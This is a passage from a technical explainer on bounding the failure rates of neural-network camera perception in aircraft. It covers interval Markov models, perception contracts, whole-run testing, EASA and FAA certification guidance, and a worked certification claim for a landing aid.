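The first three steps produce an interval Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one. "Interval" means that each probability is given as a range. The "decisions" are the moves left open in step 3, which the checker resolves in the most harmful way.

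Let $V_t(s)$ be the worst probability of failing within $t$ steps from cell $s$. It is 1 in a failed state, and $V_0$ is 0 everywhere else. For the other cells,

$$V_t(s)=\max_{q\in I(s)}\ \sum_{\hat s} q(\hat s)\max_{s'\in N(s,\hat s)}V_{t-1}(s'),$$

where $I(s)$ contains the distributions of estimates that fit the intervals and $N(s,\hat s)$ contains the cells the vehicle can reach after estimate $\hat s$.

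For the taxi example, suppose a test finds 4 errors in 2,000 independent images at the centre and 200 in 2,000 at the edge. The upper limits are 0.51 and 11.4 percent, each at 97.5 percent confidence. More errors always do harm here, so the worst case puts both rates at their limits:

$$V_t(\text{centre})=0.0051\,V_{t-1}(\text{edge})+0.9949\,V_{t-1}(\text{centre}),$$
$$V_t(\text{edge})=0.114+0.886\,V_{t-1}(\text{centre}).$$

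After 100 steps from the centre, the result is 5.6 percent. The conclusion has one probability inside another:

$$\Pr_{\text{test images}}\big[\Pr_{\text{runs}}(\text{aircraft leaves the taxiway})\le 0.056\big]\ge 0.95 .$$

The inner probability describes future taxi runs, and the outer one describes the draw of the test images.

The calculation also assumes that the surroundings vary independently from one step to the next. Suppose instead that glare is present throughout one run in ten. With glare, the network errs on 2 percent of images at the centre and on all images at the edge, and without glare it never errs. The average error rates are still 0.2 and 10 percent, so tests on images from independently chosen conditions would give the same results as before. But the aircraft now leaves the taxiway in 8.6 percent of runs, well above the bound. Engineers can add glare to the state only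 if they know about it, and doing so roughly doubles the number of cells.

### What the case studies found

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on an invented system without a camera. An agent crosses a square area towards a waypoint, using only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's position. It succeeds if it gets within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. They divided the area into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each. At $\alpha=0.05$, the lower limit on the probability of success was 69 percent from the farthest starting point and 84 percent from the nearest one they report.

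These limits are very cautious. In the experiments on changed environments, the model gave a lower limit of 58 percent on the success rate of the unchanged system, which then succeeded in all 1,000 runs. Based on the runs alone, the lower end of a 99 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 99.47 percent. The model used 115,200 estimates, but its limit was much weaker, partly because it allowed about five times as many moves between cells as the real system makes.

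Shrinking the cells raised the lower limit from 3.6 percent at 1 unit wide to 6.7 percent at 0.8 units, 69.5 percent at 0.75 and 99.98 percent at 0.5. A low limit may therefore mean only that the grid is too coarse. Peper and colleagues don't explain why the 99.98 percent figure is so far above the 69 to 84 percent they found with the same cell size and $\alpha$.

The second system was the "mountain car", a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to gain momentum between two hills to climb one of them. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. With 1,008 cells and 100 images in each, the lower limit on the probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 99.91 percent from two reported starting states. In both, the car was already near the goal and moving fast towards it, so perception errors were unlikely to affect the result.

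The confidence level in both studies needs a correction. The method divides $\alpha$ among the estimates within each cell but not among the cells. With 576 cells and a 5 percent chance of a false interval in each, the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole model. The algorithm as printed also omits intervals for estimates that did not occur in the sample. For the mountain car, an estimate that never occurs in 100 images could still have a probability as high as 5.9 percent at the method's own confidence level, or 12 percent if $\alpha$ is divided among all 1,008 cells.

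*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides $\alpha$ among the cells. It also widens each interval, because a detector's performance can vary within a cell. It estimates this variation from a curve fitted to all the data, so the guarantee depends on the curve being adequate. In a driving simulator, a car with an emergency braking system crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The model's range contained the measured crash rate for every cell size tested, while the range from a model without confidence intervals never did. This is good evidence that the corrections matter, although a system that crashes two thirds of the time is a poor test of predictions about rare failures. The 181,000 perception results came from only 500 approaches, so treating them as independent probably made the intervals too narrow.

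Computing time also limits the approach. Păsăreanu and colleagues could analyse 30 steps of taxiing in under a tenth of a second when they treated the measured error rates as exact. When they used confidence intervals instead, their tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours. Peper and colleagues used a model checker that handled 100 steps, but on a system with only two position coordinates.

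### Checking the model in a new environment

Before moving the system to a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect data there and check whether the old intervals still fit. For each cell, they start with a uniform prior over the probabilities of the estimates and update it with the new counts. They draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution. The share of draws that fall inside the old intervals is the degree of belief that the model still holds in that cell, and the median over all cells is the system's score.

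In four data sets from the unchanged environment, the score was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, the score was zero and the success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent, so the check reliably recognised severe changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, where an operator would need the check most, because they couldn't establish whether the model still applied to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the check handles those changes.

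They combine the score with the computed bound in a second nested statement: with belief $1-\gamma$, the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$. But their theorem requires the intervals to fit in every cell, and the score is a median, so it doesn't reflect how badly the worst cells fit. A network that was useless at the taxiway's edge could still get a high score. Because the method updates each cell separately, the belief that all 576 fit is the product of the beliefs for the individual cells. If each were 0.78, the product would be practically zero. To support 95 percent belief in the whole model, the average cell would need about 99.99 percent, which would take far more data or wider intervals.

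### Perception contracts

Engineers can also work backwards, asking how accurate perception must be for the controller to keep the aircraft safe. This accuracy requirement is called a perception contract. Nautilus compares it to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the limit never speeds.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a rule $M$ that gives each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

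- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the system's estimate lies in $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** the aircraft stays within its safe region whichever estimates from these sets the controller receives.

If both hold, and the contract covers every state the aircraft can reach, every run is safe. Unlike the Markov model, this argument doesn't assume that errors are independent, because correctness covers even a run in which every estimate is the worst acceptable one.

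Li and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated aircraft landing from 2.3 kilometres out, in which a network finds key points on the runway. They varied the ambient brightness and the sun's angle. Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled estimates and calculates everywhere the aircraft could go if the contract holds. If the aircraft could leave the safe region, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with large errors, and repeats the process.

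After 12 rounds, the method had produced a contract that kept the aircraft safe, and 92.4 percent of 40,000 sampled estimates conformed to it. The excluded conditions included some with nearly normal ambient light, because glare from the sun hid the key points. All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the excluded conditions were unsafe. The method clearly identified lighting conditions that affect safety, and it could do so before any flight.

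But the proof doesn't cover the actual network, because it requires every estimate to conform. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6 percent of about 30,000 estimates did, an average of 14 violations per landing. The evidence that the aircraft stays safe despite these violations is therefore the 30 landings themselves, which support a failure rate of at most 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. A team could still use the proof by counting any run with a violation as a failure, but each run would then again provide only one sample.

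Contracts are still useful for setting requirements. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives conditions on TaxiNet's estimates from the safety of the whole taxiing system. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) looks for the performance levels that keep collision risk acceptable, using a model in which the probability of detecting another aircraft falls with distance.

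### Testing whole manoeuvres

The simplest alternative is to fly the manoeuvre many times and count failures. If the runs are independent, the exact binomial bound can be used without a grid or a model of the aircraft. It also needs no assumption about how errors within a run are related, as with Pai's encounters with signs.

Whole runs also include effects that image tests leave out. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), a drone landed 51 times, using a camera in some runs and an external motion-tracking system in others. The camera-based estimate of vertical speed lagged by about half a second. In ten of the camera landings, a safety filter sent the drone back to a hover, and it landed on the second attempt. Two of the 51 landings were too fast, including one in which the camera-based speed estimate failed and stayed at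 zero throughout the descent. For this mix of runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 12 percent at 95 percent confidence.

However, each run yields only one sample. In *FalconWing*, Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025) flew a 150-gram aircraft that steers by camera alone and makes 20 control decisions per second. It landed successfully in 8 of 10 trials, which supports an upper bound of 51 percent on the failure rate, regardless of how many images the camera took. Simulators make it easier to do many runs. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used simulated taxi runs to find failures of Boeing's network, then eliminated several of these failures by retraining it.

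A Markov model needs much less data when failures are rare. In the three-state example, showing that at most one run in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 failure-free runs. With the model, about 7,400 error-free images in total are enough, because they show that the error rate is at most 0.1 percent in each of the two positions. The model needs less data because it multiplies the two error rates, but this multiplication would be invalid if a dirty lens caused both errors.

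## Using the bound in a certification case

A team has to submit its bound to a regulator together with evidence about the data, the software and the hazards, whether it tests single images or whole landings. EASA has a development process that can use such a bound, but its rules for learned systems are still proposals, and the FAA decides case by case. As of December 2026, neither agency appears to have certified a learned perception system for use in an aircraft.

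### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. They refine requirements into a design on the way down and test the result against those requirements on the way up. In a joint project that ended in March 2020, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, turning the diagram into a W. EASA expects this cycle to be a "key enabler" for approving machine learning in safety-critical applications. The table lists the steps as Cima and colleagues describe them, and the last column adds what each step means for a bound.

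| Step | What the team does | Role in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Assigns requirements to the learned component | Sets the permitted error rate and defines an error |
| Data management | Collects, labels and divides the data | Provides the test set |
| Learning process management | Chooses metrics, candidate designs and a selection method | Fixes the metric before anyone sees results |
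| Model training | Trains and compares candidates | Must leave the test set untouched |
| Learning process verification | Evaluates the chosen network on the test set | Gives a performance guarantee for the trained network |
| Model implementation | Converts the network for the flight computer | May change the error rate |
| Inference model verification and integration | Checks the speed, memory use and accuracy of the converted network | Gives a performance guarantee for the installed network |
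| Independent data and learning verification | Confirms that the data match the requirements and that the team used them correctly | Checks representativeness and the separation of the data sets |
| Requirements verification | Tests the whole system | Compares the result with the safety objective |

Two of the nine steps require a performance guarantee. The first is learning process verification, in which the team evaluates a single trained network and studies how it fails. The team can use both results in the safety assessment. The second guarantee is for the network that will run on the aircraft. If the team derives this guarantee from the first, it must show how converting the trained network for the aircraft affected its accuracy.

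The independent check of the data comes late in this sequence. If the reviewers find that the test set contains no winter landings, the bound from three steps earlier applies to a different operation, and the team has to collect new data and test again. Having the same reviewers approve the sampling plan before the test takes much less work.

### What the regulators ask for

EASA's guidance on machine learning consists of concept papers, which are not binding. EASA can make them binding through a special condition, a requirement it adds when existing rules don't cover a new technology. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition based on the rules for small airplanes, tells applicants to demonstrate compliance with "each applicable objective" of the first concept paper.

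EASA is preparing permanent rules. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September, EASA had not yet responded to them, according to the news site AVweb. This first proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation.

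In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. An autonomous cargo aircraft such as Xwing's would probably belong in that category, so the first proposal would not cover it.

The FAA had no similar set of objectives when Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compared the two regulators in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. It agrees on an issue paper with each applicant, which records how that applicant will show compliance. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as potential applicants. They also describe a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing. They expected its first edition in mid-2026,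 but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) still described it as forthcoming.

| | Generalization | Data | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept papers | "Quantifiable generalization bounds" | Data sets that suit the operational domain, without critical gaps or biases | "An adequate level of confidence" that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process |
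| FAA, in meetings with industry | "Expected error", a statistical measure of the error in use | Data that cover the domain of valid inputs | A "quantitative statistical assessment" of how good the output calculation is |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Verification that the trained model meets its requirements | Quality criteria, and rules for collecting and dividing data | Confidence that developers have found and corrected errors |

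EASA requests generalization bounds in objective LM-04, which is the closest match to the bounds that statisticians calculate. But such a bound often limits only the generalization gap, so the applicant also needs a limit on the error rate itself, which EASA covers in separate objectives for performance metrics and independent test data. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet LM-04 by combining extensive testing with theoretical analysis, such as complexity measures. For a deep network, a test-set bound is more practical because the MLEAP project's results with complexity-based bounds were inconclusive.

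EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their data sets and whether the data are representative. The FAA's list includes completeness but not representativeness. A test set that covers every condition equally could meet the FAA's criterion and still give a misleading "expected error", so the applicant should state the proportions of the conditions even if the regulator asks only about their range.

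"Confidence" also has several meanings. EASA uses the word for a judgement about the development process, and the FAA's definition seems to concern the model's output. Neither is clearly the confidence level $1-\delta$ of a performance bound. In the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues, neither regulator sets a value for this level. An applicant should agree on a value with the regulator before the test, since an applicant who chose it afterwards could pick one at which the system passes.

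EASA will initially accept only systems whose learned components have a DAL below B, use supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answers), and finish training before the system enters service. The first edition of the joint standard covers only levels C and D, because the working group, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

### What has been certified so far

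The best-documented candidate for a first certificate is Daedalean's traffic detector, which finds aircraft, birds and other hazards in camera images and alerts the pilot. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported that the company was seeking approval at DAL C from EASA and the FAA together. Such software approvals involve four audits. Daedalean had passed two by mid-2025, and the third was due to start that summer.

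The expected certification date has moved several times. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave it as early 2025, and AIN as the end of 2025. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* attributes a later estimate, early 2026, to Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme. Neither the company nor the regulators appear to have announced a certificate since. In January 2026, the defence company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean and described the firm's perception technology as "certified", but named no certificate. This is weak evidence of an approval, especially since AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* stated in late 2025 that no safety-critical AI had yet been approved in civil aviation.

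EASA's first approval may go to a different kind of product. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the agency to first certify a system that warns crews of a possible runway overrun, and then one that detects traffic.

Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how to show compliance for a non-perception system, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose a simple function at DAL D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network even though it was only one part of a larger system.

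In August 2026, Merlin (2026) announced that New Zealand's regulator had agreed with the company on the evidence needed for the learned language processing in its system for talking to air traffic control. The regulator had also completed the third audit of this communication system and the flight control computer. Completing this audit means that the regulator accepts the test evidence for both components, and one stage remains, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

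Regulators have gone further with systems used on the ground. SeeTrue (2026) announced European certification for software that finds prohibited items in scans of cabin baggage, after it completed a common European test programme. This is similar to Xwing's proposal for aircraft, in that an outside body tests the finished product. However, there is far less time to resolve a doubt on final approach than at an airport checkpoint, where a doubtful bag can be sent to a human screener.

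Neither the announcements by Destinus, Merlin and SeeTrue nor the AOPA article gives an error rate, a sample size or a confidence level, so outsiders can't tell how much performance bounds have contributed to any of these decisions.

### Should software have a failure probability?

Engineers disagree about whether a performance bound should carry much weight. Conventional software assurance does not use failure probabilities. DO-178C defines assurance as the "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence and evidence that a product meets its requirements. Supporters of this approach can point out that no feasible test can show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a regulator that insisted on measured probabilities would have to reject most flight-control software. A permitted failure rate might also tempt developers to leave a known bug in place because it rarely causes a failure.

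In ordinary code, tracing and test coverage can show where the code does something that nobody asked for. Both methods fail for a neural network. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, note that a single test input can execute all of a network's code, since the same multiplications run for every image. A team could therefore reach 100 percent coverage with one picture of a runway, and would still have to measure how often its detector misses runways.

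Durand and colleagues at Xwing draw the opposite conclusion. They would certify the network as a black box, based on its measured performance in the intended conditions. The safety objective is already a probability, so measuring the corresponding quantity on the finished product makes sense. The FAA has a related concern that the draft joint standard focuses more on development processes than on the system that will fly.

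Christensen and colleagues correctly object that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space, but a safety objective of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ permits some errors, so the applicant doesn't have to prove perfect correctness. A more serious problem is that the bound rests on assumptions that can't be checked with a black-box test. Nobody can calculate from the results whether developers looked at the test images, the sampling favoured sunny days, or a mechanic installed a different version. To rule these out, a regulator needs records of how the team worked, so EASA is right to ask for process evidence as well as measured performance.

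A third group would restrict learned components to functions whose failure does little harm. Dmitriev and colleagues show how such a component can comply with existing rules. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code. At DAL D, the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply, so the network's lack of traceability doesn't violate any rule. The restriction also lets regulators follow the FAA's stated strategy of learning from real products at low risk.

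Complying with a shorter list of objectives doesn't show that a network is accurate. For a minor failure, the applicant still has to support a limit of about 10⁻³ per flight hour, but testing can demonstrate a rate that low.

Experience at DAL D could eventually support more demanding uses, but only if operators notice the failures. If 500 aircraft each fly 200 hours in a year without a failure, the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95 percent confidence. But when a traffic detector and the pilot both overlook a glider, there is usually no record of it. To find these misses, the operator would have to compare recorded images with an independent source of traffic positions, and most such sources would not include gliders without transponders.

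Christensen and colleagues try to avoid statistics altogether. Their example is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems whose advice comes from an enormous table. Even a greatly reduced version of one table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store most of the advice in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. What they call a Safety Net corrects these in three stages:

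1. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry in the table and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong.
3. In flight, the system first looks for the situation among the stored corrections. It uses the network only if it finds none.

The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries in two simplified tables. With the corrections added, the systems gave the right answer for every entry. They took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table in one case and more than ten times less in the other. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times as large as the simplified ones, so it is not yet clear whether the method can handle them.

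For this problem, the argument is better than any performance bound because it relies on a check of every case rather than a sample. The guarantee applies only at the points in the table, so the system has to round its inputs to those points. The check also can't correct wrong advice in the table.

A camera system has no such table. To build one, engineers would need the right answer for every possible image, which would make the network largely unnecessary. A Safety Net could make the collision avoidance logic exact, but the logic would still depend on a camera or another sensor to find the other aircraft. Backups and monitors can limit the harm when the camera system fails, but they don't include a list of the cases in which the network is wrong, as the Safety Net does.

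A measured bound with good process evidence is therefore the most convincing of these options for a camera system at DAL C or D. Regulators have not yet accepted any evidence proposed for a learned camera system at DAL A or B.

### A model claim

A claim in a certification case should be specific enough for an assessor to prove it wrong. The following example uses invented numbers for a camera-based landing aid. The pilot flies the aircraft, can see the runway, and uses the aid only as a cross-check. The safety assessment classifies failure of the aid as minor.

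> With 95 percent confidence over the random choice of test approaches, version 4.2 of the landing aid, running on the installed flight computer with its monitor on, fails in at most one approach in 1,000. A failure is an approach in which, between 2 nautical miles from the runway and a height of 200 feet, the aid gives a position more than 10 metres wrong or gives no position for more than 3 seconds. The limit applies to daytime approaches to the 12 listed runways in visibility of at least 5 kilometres. It assumes that no kind of approach becomes more than twice as common as in the operator's records for 2025 and that no new kind appears. The claim lapses if anyone changes the network, the monitor, the camera, the computer or a listed runway, or if the in-service test raises an alarm.

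The operator recorded 20,800 approaches within these limits in 2025, with the aid running but hidden from the pilots. An outside custodian then drew 10,000 of them at random, and the aid failed in one. The exact binomial upper limit is 4.7 failures in 10,000 approaches. Doubling it to allow for changes in the mix gives 9.5 in 10,000, just under the claimed limit. A second failure would have raised the result to 12.6 in 10,000, and the claim would not have held.

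| Part of the claim | Evidence | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent confidence | A test plan from before the draw and a log of every evaluation | How many versions or thresholds did anyone try on these approaches? |
| Version 4.2 on the installed computer | A digital fingerprint of the software and a test on the flight hardware | Is this the version in the aircraft, and did late outputs count as failures? |
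| The definition of a failure | A hazard analysis showing that smaller errors and shorter gaps are harmless | What happens if an error of 9 metres coincides with another fault? |
| The measured position errors | Reference positions accurate to 1 metre, with every measured error above 9 metres counted as a failure | Do the aid and the reference share a runway database that could be wrong? |
| One approach in 1,000 | One failure in 10,000 approaches, and the doubled binomial limit | What caused the failure, and does it recur at one runway? |
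| The operating limits | Procedures, and an automatic switch-off outside the limits | How often do pilots use the aid outside them? |
| No kind of approach more than twice as common | Next year's timetable and weather records for several years | Which conditions could more than double, and how does the aid perform in them? |
| No new kind of approach | Runway inspections and notices of construction work | Who tells the operator about new markings, and how soon? |
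| The conditions for lapsing | A plan for checking a random sample of approaches in service | How long would the test take to detect a tripled failure rate? |

Because the custodian drew the sample at random from the whole year's approaches, the binomial limit is valid for that year without a correction for dependence between approaches, however similar some of them are. The limit applies to the next year only under the assumption about the mix. If the custodian had instead taken the first 10,000 approaches of 2025, the sample would have ended in June and contained no autumn weather.

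The single failure deserves as much attention as the calculation. If fresh tyre marks on one runway caused it, the aid may fail on every approach there for weeks, and the operator should suspend its use at that runway even though its average performance is acceptable.

The assessor should also check the conversion from failures per approach to failures per flight hour. If flights last two hours on average and include one approach each, one failure in 1,000 approaches corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. That is half of the 10⁻³ allowed for a minor failure and leaves the other half for the camera, the computer and the display. But if pilots start to rely on the aid in cloud, its failure could be major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour on a transport airplane. The same rate would then be 50 times too high, even if the other components never failed, and the test approaches would no longer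 represent how pilots use the aid.
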